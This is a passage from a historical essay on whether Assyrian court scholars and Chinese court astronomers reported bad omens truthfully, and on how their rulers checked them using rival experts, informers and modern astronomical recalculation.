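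Meanwhile, the real king kept out of sight, and his scholars addressed him as "the farmer". The title presumably protected him, since an omen about a king could not apply to a farmer. He stayed in contact with his experts. *SAA 01 028. Donating Land* (Parpola, 1987) lists a letter between "the 'farmer'" at the royal court and two exorcists, one of whom was Urad-Gula's father, Adad-šumu-uṣur.

Three letters in Oracc's list, from either 679 or 674 BC, indicate how long a reign could last. The first, about the enthronement of a substitute, dates from the fifteenth day of the sixth month, and the third, about his burial, from the twenty-fifth day of the ninth. Lunar months average 29.5 days, so the letters are about 99 days apart, close to the hundred days that historians usually give as the full term. The second letter dates from two months into the reign, and its modern editors call it "The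 Substitute King Reveals a Conspiracy". If the substitute knew how his reign would end, he had little reason to fear the conspirators or the king.

At the end of the term the substitute died, and the real king returned to his throne. The scholars could then say that the omen had come true, since a king had died.

### The death of Damqî and his queen

The fullest account of a substitute's death is a letter from around 671 BC by Mar-Issar, Esarhaddon's agent in Babylonia (SAA 10 352). The substitute, Damqî, was the son of the *šatammu* of the city of Akkad, a chief administrator with high religious authority.

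According to Nissinen's translation, Damqî had "ruled" Assyria, Babylonia and all the other countries, and he died on the same night as his queen, though the day is lost. Mar-Issar says that Damqî died as a substitute for Esarhaddon and to save the life of Šamaš-šumu-ukin, the crown prince of Babylon. The eclipse threatened the crown prince because it had affected Babylon. Mar-Issar writes that Damqî "met his fate for their redemption", but does not say how the couple died or who killed them. He also does not say how long Damqî had reigned, so we cannot use the letter to confirm that a substitute always served a hundred days.

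Mar-Issar describes what happened afterwards in far more detail. He and his colleagues prepared a tomb, dressed the bodies finely, displayed them, and buried and mourned them with honour. They burnt an offering and performed many rituals, including exorcisms, purifications and penitential psalms. He calls the rituals "extremely successful" and tells Esarhaddon that he can be satisfied. He could not tell whether the rituals had averted anything, only that he and his colleagues had performed them and that Esarhaddon was alive.

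He wrote to Esarhaddon that although the gods had given the king a long life, the king should stay out of the open country until the period of the eclipse had passed. He also reported that the people of Akkad had been frightened and that he and his colleagues had calmed them down. He had heard that the chief administrators and other officials of Babylonia were frightened too. An agent who only wanted to please the king could have left all this out.

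Mar-Issar also mentions a prophetess who, before the rituals, had told Damqî "You will take over the kingship!" and had spoken to him in front of an assembly of the country. Her words made his selection look like a divine decision. She also spoke of revealing her lord's "thieving polecat", a phrase nobody can now explain with confidence. If Esarhaddon distrusted Damqî's family, the ritual gave him a convenient way to get rid of its son, but Mar-Issar doesn't mention any such motive.

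### Did remedies make scholars more honest?

A remedy made it safer to report bad news. When a scholar predicted the king's death but also brought a ritual, the king had something to do about the news besides fear it, and he needed the scholar alive and willing to help. In the reporting inequality, the remedy lowers M, the harm a scholar expects from telling, so a scholar who would have hidden the news may report it even if the king doesn't punish concealment more harshly or inspect more closely.

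The substitute king ritual suggests that this worked at least some of the time. The ritual was expensive, frightened the public and kept Esarhaddon off his throne for months. His scholars still told him when it was necessary, and they did it together. Oracc lists five senders for the letter about enthroning the first substitute, among them two chief scribes, the king's exorcist and a lamenter. As a group of five senior men, they could share the blame for such advice.

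The same list of names shows a potential conflict of interest, because it includes experts whose own work was performing rituals. If only astrologers had reported on the sky, the experts who identified a threat would have been separate from those who performed the rituals against it, but in practice the roles overlapped. Bel-le'i was an exorcist who also reported on the sky, and at the end of his alarming report he urged the king to "perform many" of something. The next word has broken off, but "rituals" is the obvious guess.

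A man named Kudurru was more openly trying to sell his services. His letter does not say whether he was the diviner whom the conspirators took to Harran. In *SAA 10 371. Plant of Life and Sorceresses to the King*, translated by Parpola (1993), he complains that the king had not responded to a "plant of life" he had obtained for an eclipse and sent the year before. He had also sent "many sorceresses", and he now recommended an exorcist who had performed three kinds of ritual for a local commandant. The king's silence suggests that he did not accept everything his experts offered.

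The inequality can include this motive. Suppose an exorcist expects pay and favour worth 10 from a ritual, but loses 4 through the king's displeasure at the news. If the danger is real, he gains 6 by reporting it, even if nobody would ever have found out that he had hidden it. If the danger is not real, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a colleague exposes the false alarm and a penalty of 50 if so, he expects to lose another 5. He still gains 1, so he raises the alarm. If the chance of exposure is 30 per cent, he expects to lose 15 instead of 5 and would end up 9 worse off, so he keeps quiet. Remedies therefore make scholars more willing to report true dangers, but they can also reward false alarms, so the king needs someone else to check.

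No surviving letter proves that a scholar invented a danger to sell a ritual, though a scholar who did so probably wouldn't have written it down. Some evidence suggests that scholars didn't do this. Irašši-ilu's advice to stay indoors brought him no work, and the scholar who wrote about the cloudy eclipse told the king to rejoice when he could have frightened him. Still, court experts' livelihoods depended on being needed, as Urad-Gula had found out.

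A second objection to remedies is that they may harm someone else. A namburbi required some offerings and an afternoon of the king's time, and it sent the evil into a river. The substitute king ritual protected the king, and made it safer for his scholars to warn him, by killing a man and a woman. Neither had any part in the reporting inequality. If the scholars had been wrong about an eclipse, Damqî, the substitute, would still have died, while Esarhaddon would have lost a few months.

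Damqî, at least, came from a powerful family, and his death worried other powerful men. Near the end of his letter, Mar-Issar suggests appointing "a common man" as chief administrator, as had happened before. Nissinen takes this to mean someone from outside the great families of Babylonia. He would make the regular offerings and burn incense at the festivals. The next time an eclipse affected Babylonia, he would be the substitute. Mar-Issar does not say why he preferred a commoner, but a commoner's death would have frightened fewer of the officials Esarhaddon needed.

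## How did Assyrian kings check what their scholars told them?

Assyrian kings needed their experts to check one another, because an exorcist could profit from a false alarm and Kalbu's circle had hidden real dangers. A king could put the same question to several diviners separately, collect reports from other cities, show one scholar's claim to his rivals, or make everyone swear to inform on one another. Most of the evidence comes from the reign of Esarhaddon, who trusted few people after his father's murder.

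### Diviners who could not confer

Sennacherib's father, Sargon II, died in battle in 705 BC, and nobody ever found his body. In a text that Assyriologists call the *Sin of Sargon*, Sennacherib describes how he tried to learn what his father had done to deserve this. He divided his palace diviners into three or four groups that could not approach or speak to one another, and had them ask the god Šamaš about Sargon's sins by extispicy, the reading of animal entrails. The blog post *the early iron age revival of state v* (2018) quotes a translation.

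The tablet is badly damaged at this point. The words about dividing the diviners and the start of the clause about keeping them apart survive, but modern editors have supplied the number of groups and the ban on speaking. The event is doubtful too. In *Ancient Knowledge Networks*, Robson describes the text as propaganda from Esarhaddon's reign and suspects that its author attributed Esarhaddon's reliance on diviners to Sennacherib. The ancient author blames Sargon for neglecting Assyria's gods in favour of Babylonia's, and Sennacherib for going too far the other way. The story suited Esarhaddon because his policy was a compromise between the two.

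The panels may therefore never have met. But the author wanted readers to accept a politically convenient finding, and he evidently thought it would be more convincing if the diviners had worked apart. Educated Assyrians must have known that diviners could agree on an answer beforehand, as Kalbu's partners had. The story also suggests that a king could abuse the method by announcing that his separate panels agreed, since nobody outside the palace could have checked.

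Keeping experts apart works best when honest experts would give the same answer. If three men watch the same eclipse and one describes it differently, he has probably made a mistake or lied. But a sheep's liver has nothing to do with a dead king's sins. If each panel killed its own sheep and read it honestly, and each sheep was as likely to give a yes as a no, three panels would agree only a quarter of the time and four panels an eighth, so a king who took disagreement as a sign of lying would usually be suspecting honest men.

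Panels that always agreed would be more suspicious, but their agreement would not prove that they had met in secret. Separating the panels would stop them from conferring, but each could still have guessed which answer the king wanted, like the worker in Prendergast's model who reports his manager's opinion back to her. The king could have made guessing harder by hiding his own view, although that would have been difficult for a son asking why the gods had killed his father.

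### Reading a second sheep

Diviners also repeated an extispicy to confirm the result. One oracle query reprinted in *Who Will Appear Before the City?* lists the findings from two animals. The first had 16 coils in its colon and the second had 14. In the second, a ram, the diviner also found a "foot" mark on the part of the liver called the "finger" and noted that the heart was normal.

The diviner recorded the marks and noted that he had done two readings. A colleague could compare his list with the standard texts and dispute his conclusion. But the colleague could not recount the coils once the sheep was gone, so a diviner who invented the marks was fairly safe. A second reading could expose a mistake or an unclear result, but a diviner who read both animals could repeat his lie.

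A king could also repeat the reading until he got the answer he wanted. If each sheep is as likely to be favourable as unfavourable, he has a seven in eight chance of getting a favourable one within three sheep. To prevent this, he would have to fix the number of readings in advance and keep a record of them all. The query at least shows a diviner recording more than one reading.

### The same sky from several cities

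The sky was easier to check, because people in different cities could watch the same event. Robson notes that Esarhaddon recruited some scholars who had stayed in Babylonia into a royal network of observers. An astrologer in Nineveh who wanted to hide an eclipse then had to worry about what his colleagues in Babylon or Uruk would write. In the reporting inequality, each additional observer raises q, the chance of discovery. (Some Chinese emperors ran two astronomical bureaus for the same reason.)

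Much of what observers reported was routine, such as whether the moon and the sun had been visible together on the fourteenth day of the month, around full moon. Oracc's edition of Bel-le'i's report begins with such a sighting, which was taken as a sign of reliable speech and a happy land. Lunar eclipses happen only at full moon, so an astrologer who regularly reported on the full moon was due to write just when there might be bad news. If he sent nothing that month while his colleagues in other cities described an eclipse, the king could ask him why.

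A scholar who missed an event in the sky could blame the clouds. Bel-ušezib did so in a letter that Archaeology quotes, but added that "maybe they observed it" in other cities. If each of five cities has a 30 per cent chance of cloud, independently of the others, the chance that all five are cloudy on the same night is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. The true chance would be higher, because Babylon and Borsippa are close together and share most of their weather, but the king would still usually have received a report from at least one city.

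The king could learn from the network what had happened in the sky, but not what it meant. An observer in Uruk who described an eclipse accurately would have exposed Kalbu's partners only if he also quoted the omen that went with it.

Reports from several cities were also less useful if the observers were not independent. The Babylonian astrologer Marduk-šapik-zeri, who had lost Esarhaddon's favour, tried to win it back by offering the king his own skill and his connections to "twenty competent scholars worthy of royal desire", including a diviner from Elam, exorcists from Assyria, physicians and chanters. If Esarhaddon had hired all twenty, they would have owed their places to the same man.

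Some observers also had divided loyalties. Ashurbanipal ruled Assyria while his brother Šamaš-šumu-ukin ruled Babylon under him, and the Assyriologist Jennifer Singletary wonders whether Ashurbanipal kept in touch with Babylonian scholars partly to learn of any uprising there. His brother rebelled in 652 BC. Robson dates the last known astrological report from Babylonia to 649 BC, in the middle of the war, so at least one observer there was still writing to Ashurbanipal. The king then had to consider the observer's loyalty as well as the quality of his observations.

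### Was it Venus?

Around 669 BC, an astrologer whose name is lost told Esarhaddon that Venus was visible in Adar, the last month of the year. Two of the king's senior astrologers disagreed. Nabû-ahhe-eriba called the man "a vile man, an ignoramus, a cheat!" Balasî, who tutored the crown prince, asked "who is he?" and told the king that the man did not understand the difference between Mercury and Venus.

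Both men were answering a claim that somebody else had sent to the king, so someone, most likely Esarhaddon himself, must have shown it to them or told them about it. Balasî may have asked his question out of pure contempt, or the king may not have told him who had sent the claim. Hiding the name would have been sensible, because a critic who does not know whose work he is judging finds it harder to protect a friend or attack an enemy.

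A third scholar, the chief scribe Issar-šumu-ereš, may have joined the Venus dispute. Oracc's list of the scholars' letters includes one in which he refutes a sighting of Mercury. It dates from the twenty-fifth of Adar in the Assyrian year 670, or early 669 by the modern calendar. The timing fits the dispute, but he could have been writing about something else.

The king could settle this question by waiting. Mercury and Venus both stay close to the sun and appear low in the sky around dawn or dusk, so an observer could easily confuse them at first sight. But Mercury disappears again within weeks, while Venus climbs higher and remains visible for months. Balasî's criticism was useful to the king because it named a specific mistake that others could check. Nabû-ahhe-eriba's "cheat" was an accusation about the man's motives, which the king could not confirm by watching the sky.

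Scholars competed for places near the king, which gave them a reason to find one another's mistakes and to invent some. Suppose that 10 of every 100 reports are bad, and that rivals denounce 9 of those 10 but also, out of spite or ambition, 36 of the 90 good ones. The king then receives 45 denunciations, of which only 9 are justified. If he dismissed every scholar a rival denounced, he would be wrong four times out of five. He would do better to respond to a denunciation by checking the disputed report against the sky.

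Rivalry could also fail because the rivals were too close to one another. Urad-Gula's family, which dominated Esarhaddon's circle, descended from a single scribe, Nabu-zuqup-kenu. In *The Decline and Fall of the Assyrian Court Scholar*, Jones (2023) used social network analysis to map the scholars' connections and study their changing status. He argues that an inner circle kept its power under Esarhaddon by controlling access to the king, while outsiders with little influence hoped to get in. The outsiders had the strongest motive to expose a pact among the insiders, but the king was least likely to hear them. Bel-ušezib was still an outsider when he told Esarhaddon about Kalbu.

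Harsh criticism could also discourage honest reports. An astrologer who had watched Balasî and Nabû-ahhe-eriba attack a colleague might wait until he was certain before he wrote. A few days' delay did little harm when the report was about Venus, but a delay in reporting a half-hidden eclipse might have left the king too little time for a ritual. Nobody knows whether the unnamed astrologer they attacked lost his position.

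### An empire of informers

In 672 BC, Esarhaddon made people across his empire swear a covenant, a binding agreement with the gods as witnesses, to protect him and his heir Ashurbanipal. Tushingham (2024), in *Creating an Empire of Informers*, explains that they had to watch one another for disloyalty, report anything suspicious to the crown, and in certain cases act against dissidents themselves. Treaties in the region had required partners to report plots since the third millennium BC, but this is the first well-documented attempt by an empire to make its whole population do so. Esarhaddon ruled about seventy provinces and many client states, and could not watch everyone himself.

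Scholars also had to swear to Esarhaddon's treaty, which included a duty to report plots. In the first month of 672 BC, Issar-šumu-ereš wrote to the king about gathering scribes for the treaty ceremonies, and eight days later about scholars who were to enter the treaty. Esarhaddon intended it to stop usurpers rather than careless astrologers. But a usurper needed the gods' approval, and Sasî's supporters went to the diviner Kudurru to get it. The duty to report plots therefore also covered experts who gave oracles to plotters.

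The covenant could reveal what people said in private. The other checks compared the reports that scholars sent to the king, but an informer might tell him that the scholars had agreed on those reports beforehand. If ten men share a secret and an oath raises each man's independent chance of revealing it from 3 to 10 per cent, the chance that at least one of them does rises from about 26 to about 65 per cent.

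An informer still had to reach the king, and under Sennacherib at least one had failed. In Taylor's podcast interview *Christopher Jones*, Jones says that some Babylonians, probably goldsmiths, learned that Sennacherib's son Urad-Mullissu was planning to kill him. Two of the prince's accomplices led one of the would-be informers, blindfolded, to Urad-Mullissu and told him that he was standing before the king. After he reported the plot, they took off the blindfold and he saw the prince. The plotters killed three people to keep the secret.

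Jones also found that none of the officials who had controlled the locks and access to Sennacherib's palaces appears in the legal documents of Esarhaddon's reign. He found the same break among the charioteers stationed in Nineveh and suspects that the charioteers had joined the coup. Whatever happened to these officials, Esarhaddon had good reason not to depend on them. People could also reach him by letter, and Radner, in *Royal Pen Pals*, counts total strangers among those who corresponded with Assyrian kings. But letters also had to pass through other people's hands.

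The covenant also encouraged false accusations. A subject who overheard an ambiguous remark had sworn to report it, and if he kept quiet, someone else might report both the remark and his silence. Like the astrologer who saw a faint ring around the moon, he would speak up on weaker evidence if the penalty for silence was heavier. The oath also gave a man with a grudge a respectable reason to accuse his enemy.

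Tushingham treats the *Story of Ahiqar*, an Aramaic tale about a false accusation, as a literary response to the covenant. Ahiqar is a wise counsellor at the Assyrian court who adopts his nephew and secures him a position there. The nephew persuades Esarhaddon that his uncle is a traitor, and the king sends an officer to kill him. Ahiqar survives only because he once saved the officer from the same fate. The tale is fiction, and its oldest known copy is a papyrus from fifth-century Egypt, so we can't use it to judge how often such things happened. But its author expected readers to believe that a king who listened to informers could condemn his best advisor.

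Historians cannot tell how many of the officials Esarhaddon executed in 670 BC were guilty. Any wrongful execution would have taught the survivors that loyalty did not protect them, and made it more dangerous to tell the king anything he disliked.

The covenant made this worse by demanding feelings as well as actions. Subjects had to love Ashurbanipal, the crown prince, as they loved their own lives, and to examine their own attitudes as well as their neighbours'. Nobody can observe love directly, so the safest course was to display it. Although the covenant made it riskier to hide bad news, it could also make it riskier to report, because a scholar with bad news about Ashurbanipal, such as an omen against him, might reasonably have worried that reporting it would look like a lack of love.

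### A king who wanted to know

The four checks worked only if the king was willing to keep the diviners apart, write to the other cities, show the Venus report to Balasî and act on the denunciations. Esarhaddon was willing because he was afraid. In the interview with Taylor, Jones describes him as full of paranoia and obsessed with uncovering plots, and traces this to his fear of ending up like his father. His fear also made him dangerous to the people who brought him warnings.

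Ashurbanipal needed scholars less in one respect, because he had studied the texts himself. One diviner even asked him whether to add some newly suggested omens about lungs and livers to the standard extispicy series, which colleagues used to check whether a diviner had read the signs correctly. If the king decided what went into the series, his experts could quote it accurately and still be telling him what he had approved. Robson finds the new omens on only one or two tablets, so the project doesn't seem to have got far. After his war with Babylon, scholars also added Ashurbanipal, his brother and his Elamite enemies to the tradition of omens about famous rulers.

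Evidence for court scholarship becomes much scarcer from about 650 BC. Robson also looked at how often physicians, exorcists, diviners and chief scribes witnessed the legal documents of courtiers at Nineveh.

| Period | Dated documents | Documents with a scholar as witness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargon II and Sennacherib (721–681 BC) | 136 | 7 | 5% |
| Esarhaddon and early Ashurbanipal (680–649 BC) | 175 | 12 | 7% |
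| Later Ashurbanipal and his successors (about 648–612 BC) | 93 | 2 | 2% |

These numbers are small. If scholars had kept witnessing documents at the middle period's rate, we would expect about six such documents from the last period instead of two. A gap that large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

Assyrians named each year after a senior official chosen by the king, often a provincial governor. In the 640s and 630s BC, Ashurbanipal increasingly gave this honour to his palace staff, including the chief cupbearer, the chief fuller (who was in charge of cleaning cloth) and the chief singer. His successors added a chief cook. Robson concludes that the king now trusted his domestic staff more than his scholars or generals. That may be right, but the honour does not prove that Ashurbanipal asked them for advice.

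Robson attributes the decline to the collapse of the court system as a whole, perhaps because of the cost of the Babylonian war of 652–648 BC. She admits that some of her conclusions are "arguments from silence". Simo Parpola and Julian Reade have suggested instead that the administration moved to another palace in 646 BC and that its later archives are lost or still in the ground. Parpola also points to the growing use of papyrus, leather and writing-boards, which perish. Robson doubts that the switch to these materials explains the missing scholarly letters, because Ashurbanipal revered cuneiform learning. The witness lists partly support her, since the courtiers continued to write their legal documents on clay.

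Jones dates the start of the decline earlier than Robson, who thinks scholarship flourished for the first decades of Ashurbanipal's reign. Jones finds that the centrality scores of all the scholars, which measure how well connected they were, fell as soon as Ashurbanipal became king. Jones thinks the king deliberately reduced the influence of a group that had become too powerful, even while collecting its texts for his own library. This finding depends on which letters from before 650 BC happened to survive, but not on the lack of letters after that date.

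If Jones is right, the inner circle's control of access under Esarhaddon gave his successor, Ashurbanipal, a reason to push all the scholars aside. Ashurbanipal could read the omen texts himself, but he still needed someone to tell him what people had seen in other cities. The only surviving list of kings and their chief scholars written after his reign names no chief scholar for the next king, Aššur-etel-ilani, who became king as a child.

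## Did Chinese court astronomers report bad omens truthfully?

Researchers have found that the solar eclipse records in China's dynastic histories are mostly accurate, but that most records of one terrible omen involving Mars are false. Officials copied thousands of dated sightings into these histories, and astronomers can calculate where the sun, moon and planets stood on each date. Omens read from sheep's livers in the seventh century BC can't be checked this way.

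### Checking an eclipse from AD 201

The imperial chronicle in the *History of the Later Han* has a single entry for the year 201, which reports a solar eclipse at the new moon of the third month. It gives the day as *dingmao*, the fourth in the repeating cycle of sixty that Chinese astronomers used to name days. No eclipse happened then, and Morgan (2017) tries to explain the entry in *Remarks on the Source, Selection, Reliability, and Function of the Non-terrestrial Events*.

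A solar eclipse can happen only at new moon, when the moon passes between the sun and the earth. In 201 the third month began on 21 April, and on that day the moon never came within eight degrees of the sun, about sixteen times its own width. That date was day 34 of the cycle, and day 4 had fallen thirty days earlier, on 22 March, the first day of the second month. Shortly after six that morning, the moon covered about 5 per cent of the sun as seen from Luoyang, the Later Han capital. The Chinese character for "three" has one more stroke than the character for "two", so Morgan concludes that a copyist added a stroke by mistake.

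The chronicler gave both the month and the cycle day of the eclipse. The two disagree, so a researcher can check which one matches a real eclipse. If the chronicler had given only the month, the eclipse would look invented. Researchers need to use this method with restraint, because correcting enough characters can make almost any false record match an eclipse.

### The case for manipulation

In "An Interpretation of the Portents in the Ts'ien-Han-shu" (1950), the historian Hans Bielenstein compared how many bad omens were recorded for each Former Han emperor. He concluded that officials used the omens to admonish their rulers. He thought they almost never invented eclipses but often left real ones out.

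Wolfram Eberhard went further in "The Political Function of Astronomy and Astronomers in Han China" (1957). He suggested that some of the men who reported omens did not believe in them and used them "merely as political weapons". He traced the careers of fifteen officials who sent the emperor memorials about omens and found that most had clear political loyalties.

Huang Yi-long's evidence (1991) is harder to explain away, because he calculated where Mars had actually been. He studied a sign that Chinese astrologers called "Mars guarding the Heart". Mars normally drifts eastwards through the stars, but about every two years it seems to stop, move backwards for a while and stop again. Occasionally it does this near Antares, the bright red star in the Heart, the court's own constellation. According to Morgan, Huang found that the official histories record the sign 23 times, and that 17 of those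 cases never happened. He also found that Mars really did linger near Antares about 40 times, so the histories record at most six of the real cases, or about 15 per cent.

Bielenstein's argument is the weakest of these. Pankenier (2012), in *On the Reliability of Han Dynasty Solar Eclipse Records*, adopts the historian Martin Kern's criticisms that Bielenstein ignored good omens and that writers often decided an event was a bad omen only decades after the reign in which it happened. Morgan (2019), in *Don't Listen to the Sceptics*, notes that only one of Eberhard's fifteen officials ever served in the astronomical bureau, and that was decades after the report Eberhard cites. Their careers are evidence of how politicians used portents, but not of whether astronomers reported them accurately.

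### The Han eclipses, recalculated

Pankenier compared all 127 dated solar eclipses in the Han histories with a modern catalogue and could not confirm ten of them, or 8 per cent. Of the 55 records from the Former Han and the reign of the usurper Wang Mang, 15 have faulty dates. He could still identify the eclipse in eight of these cases because the mistake was a common copying slip, but he would accept the other seven only with further evidence. Three of the 72 Later Han records are for days on which, by his reckoning, nobody in China could have seen an eclipse. He found no proof of a political motive behind any of these ten records.

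Morgan's own table of Later Han eclipses explains two of the three records. Pankenier places one in January 75 and another in January 138, and suggests that both were failed predictions. Morgan dates them to 26 December 75 and 18 January 139. Both dates fit the cycle days in the records, and people in China could have seen an eclipse on each. The second record also credits the sighting to Kuaiji, on the south-east coast, and the eclipse of 139 was visible only in the south-east. Only the third record, from March 178, still has no good explanation.

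The earlier records are also far too accurate to be explained by luck. About 2,800 new moons fell between 206 BC and AD 23, and the historian Homer Dubs counted 98 eclipses in that period that were visible somewhere in China. An official who invented an eclipse at a random new moon would have matched a real one only 3 or 4 times in 100. Dubs found that 38 of the 55 records were correct as they stood.

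Pankenier's defence of the worst records is less convincing. He argues that they cannot be inventions because, even when almost every part of the date is wrong, a visible eclipse occurred in the recorded year. But with 98 eclipses in about 228 years, an invented record would pass that test roughly two times in five.

Only one record looks like a political invention, an eclipse in 186 BC under the unpopular Empress Dowager Lü. When a real total eclipse occurred in 181 BC, she told her attendants, "this is because of me". The historian Sima Qian, writing around 100 BC, mentions only the 181 BC eclipse. The 186 BC eclipse first appears in a history written about 150 years after his, so a later writer probably added it, rather than her own astronomers.

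Inventing an eclipse while the emperor was alive was dangerous. Falsely reporting a portent was a capital crime, and the Han government executed one high official for falsely reporting that a fire had damaged government buildings. Honest reports from distant provinces could also expose a lie told in the capital, as they could in Esarhaddon's network of observers. In 116, the bureau missed an eclipse that was visible only in the north-east, and heard about it from Liaodong, near Korea.

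### Eclipses that nobody recorded

An astronomer who keeps quiet about an eclipse leaves no false record to find. Of the 83 eclipses visible from the capital between 206 BC and AD 23, 28 are missing from the histories. Pankenier blames political unrest, laxity and cronyism for the periods of poor record-keeping, and does not think officials suppressed eclipses to please particular emperors. He relies on Dubs, who found that observers recorded every plainly visible eclipse for stretches of more than half a century and missed whole groups at other times. He also cites another researcher, who found a similar rate, 68 per cent, for Chinese sightings of temporary objects in the sky between 600 and 1600. But those objects included comets, which were also bad omens, so officials could have suppressed both at the same rate.

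The Later Han provides a better test. Morgan counts 71 eclipses that people in Luoyang could have seen, and the main list omits nine of them. Five of these covered about 3 per cent of the sun or less, so observers could easily have missed them. Cloud may explain the other four, since the same list includes seven eclipses that only the provinces reported, even though they should have been easy to see from Luoyang.

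The largest missing eclipse, in AD 64, covered 98 per cent of the sun and should have dimmed even a cloudy day. Another Han work mentions it and adds that the watchers at Luoyang did not see it. So someone recorded the eclipse and someone else left it out, by accident or on purpose.

The share of visible eclipses that astronomers recorded rose from 66 per cent in the earlier period to 87 per cent in the Later Han, when officials argued about portents more than ever. If astronomers had mainly been hiding eclipses out of fear, we would expect the share to fall. Perhaps the arguments made hiding harder, because a critic of the government could have embarrassed the bureau with any eclipse it failed to report.

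### From the observer to the historian

Many people handled a report of a sighting before it entered an official history, and each of them could change it, starting with the observer. On 19 February 193, the head of the bureau, Wang Li, announced at about 2:05 p.m. that the time for an expected eclipse had passed. The court officials congratulated the emperor, who secretly ordered another official to keep watching. The eclipse began at about 3:45 p.m., within a few minutes of the time that modern calculation gives. A senior official asked the emperor to punish Wang Li, but the emperor refused, saying that blaming the astronomers would only add to his own lack of virtue. Wang Li's mistake seems to have been honest, but everybody at court was glad to believe it.

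The bureau had its own reason to keep accurate records. In 226 one expert called the solar eclipse the most essential test of the mathematics behind the calendar, so recording an eclipse that never happened would have spoiled the astronomers' data.

The astronomers had more freedom in interpreting an eclipse than in reporting it. A lost biography said that a palace official complained that the bureau had made light of the eclipse of 158, which he linked to a prophecy that the dynasty would fall. He questioned the head of the bureau, Chen Yuan, who told him the truth. Liang Ji, the most powerful man in the government, resented Chen for not covering it up. He had Chen accused of losing instruments, and Chen died in prison. Morgan calls the story fantastical, but calculation confirms that the eclipse happened. Pankenier, following the historian Rafe de Crespigny, holds that officials generally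 manipulated the interpretation of signs rather than the facts. Kalbu's circle had done much the same when they called bad signs "obscure".

The emperor could also keep a true report from everyone else. Emperor Ming of the Southern Qi dynasty, who ruled from 494 to 498, read the reports of portents and locked them away because he did not want the news to spread. The historian of his dynasty therefore had to end his list of portents in 494. So a gap in the histories doesn't prove that astronomers hid anything from the ruler.

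Finally, historians and copyists altered records long after the records could anger anyone. The fourth-century historian Yuan Hong describes an eclipse in 180, five days before new moon, when no eclipse is possible. He uses it to introduce a memorial attacking the palace eunuchs. Another history dates the memorial to 179, a year with a real eclipse. Morgan considers Yuan Hong's account the closest thing to a fabrication in the sources he compared. Other changes were attempts at correction. A copyist had turned "seventh month" into "tenth month" in the record of an eclipse in the year 70, so the day no longer fitted. Fan Ye, who wrote the *History of the Later Han* in the fifth century, tried to fix the mismatch by changing the day, which had been right.

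### The chancellor who died for Mars

According to the official history, Mars was guarding the Heart, a Chinese constellation, in 7 BC. The World of Chinese's *Sky Signal* (2020) describes how Emperor Cheng then blamed his chancellor, Zhai Fangjin, for mismanaging the state and forced him to take his own life, but the emperor still died less than a month later.

In 1990 the historians Chang and Huang calculated that Mars had been far from Antares. Mars was between Corvus and Virgo, while Antares is in Scorpius, on the other side of Libra. They conclude that somebody invented the sighting for political ends. Nobody knows who invented it or whether that person worked in the bureau.

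Whoever invented the omen used a threat to the emperor to attack his minister. The Assyrian court had similarly moved a predicted death from Esarhaddon to his substitute, Damqî, though Damqî was not accused of anything. *The Hermeneutics of Omens* (2015) dates the practice of removing chancellors over portents to the reign of Emperor Yuan, Cheng's father, and argues that omens served court factions and did little to restrain the emperor. An emperor who wanted to save a minister could take the blame himself.

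In an older story, Mars threatened Lord Jing of Song, who refused to let the harm fall on his chief minister, and Mars moved away that night. A historian who knew this story might have added Mars to the account of Zhai's death to make the emperor look worse than Lord Jing. Huang thinks historians did sometimes invent signs to create such parallels. But Chang and Huang treat the false sighting of 7 BC as something the court heard at the time. They suggest that people may not have questioned it because they believed a planet could leave its predicted path if Heaven wished. If an astronomer had objected that Mars should be in Virgo, the sign would only have seemed more remarkable.

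True portents could get ministers dismissed too. Morgan counted about 195 actions that emperors took in response to solar eclipses between AD 23 and 618. They included 30 general amnesties, 20 invitations to criticise the government and 28 dismissals of one of the three highest ministers. Most of the dismissed men moved to another post, and many had asked to go. After an eclipse in 221, officials urged Emperor Wen of Wei to dismiss his defender-in-chief. He replied that the warning was meant for the head of state, not his "right hand", and forbade officials to impeach the top ministers over portents again.

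### Why eclipses and planets differ

Huang's results and Pankenier's can both be right, because they tested different signs. A third set of records helps explain the difference. In *Celestial Events Recorded in Memoir of Ming Dynasty*, Ma and Liu recalculated events reported in the court chronicles of the Ming (1368–1644), including many in which the moon or a planet passed close to another object.

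| Sign | Source | Records | Wrong or unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar eclipses | Later Han list | 72 | 11% |
| Mars lingering near Antares | Official histories | 23 | 74% |
| Close approaches of the moon and planets | Ming court chronicles | about 2,600 | 4.1% of those checked |

A false report of a large solar eclipse was easier to challenge than a false report that Mars was lingering in the Heart constellation. A large eclipse happens in daylight, over several provinces, on a day when astronomers are already watching. From the third century AD, astronomers could also predict eclipses with growing success, so an expert could challenge a false report even after a cloudy day. Anyone could see Mars, but only someone who knew the constellations could say whether it was in the Heart, and whether it was "lingering" was partly a matter of judgement. Ouyang adds in *隱沒於星光後的天文黑暗史* that emperors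 expressly banned the study of astronomy, which would have reduced the number of people able to object. But if Morgan is right that anyone could practise mathematical astronomy under the Han, such a ban cannot explain the case of Zhai Fangjin.

Even experts could be slow to object to a false planetary record. The *History of the Former Han* places a gathering of all five visible planets in the constellation Eastern Well in late 206 BC, when the dynasty was being founded. The gathering actually took place in May 205 BC. In the fifth century AD, the scholar Gao Yun ridiculed the earlier date because the sun is on the other side of the sky at that time of year, and Mercury and Venus never stray far from the sun. The date had stood for more than three centuries, although his argument required no telescope.

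The Ming records show that astronomers did not lie merely because their reports were hard to check. Few people at court could have verified that the moon had passed close to Saturn on a particular night, yet the reports are nearly all correct. *《明实录》天象记录的统计分析* (Liu and Ma, 2018), a Chinese paper on the same chronicles, traces the errors mainly to compiling and copying. Most of these events had little political value, so nobody gained much by inventing them.

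The reporting inequality can also cover invented news if we replace the harm from telling the truth with G, the gain from a lie. An astronomer lies when G is greater than q × C, the chance of discovery times the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 100 and a false report that would ruin a rival is worth 20. A false eclipse has a 95 per cent chance of discovery, so the expected penalty is 95 and he doesn't report it. A false report about Mars and Antares has a 10 per cent chance of discovery, so the expected penalty is only 10 and he makes it. An invented approach of the moon to Saturn is just as hard to check, but he would gain almost nothing from it, so he reports what he saw.

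The comparison is limited because the Ming chronicles are closer to the astronomers' own notes than the official histories are, so fewer writers had a chance to embellish them. Some of Huang's 17 false sightings may have been added by historians rather than reported to an emperor by astronomers.

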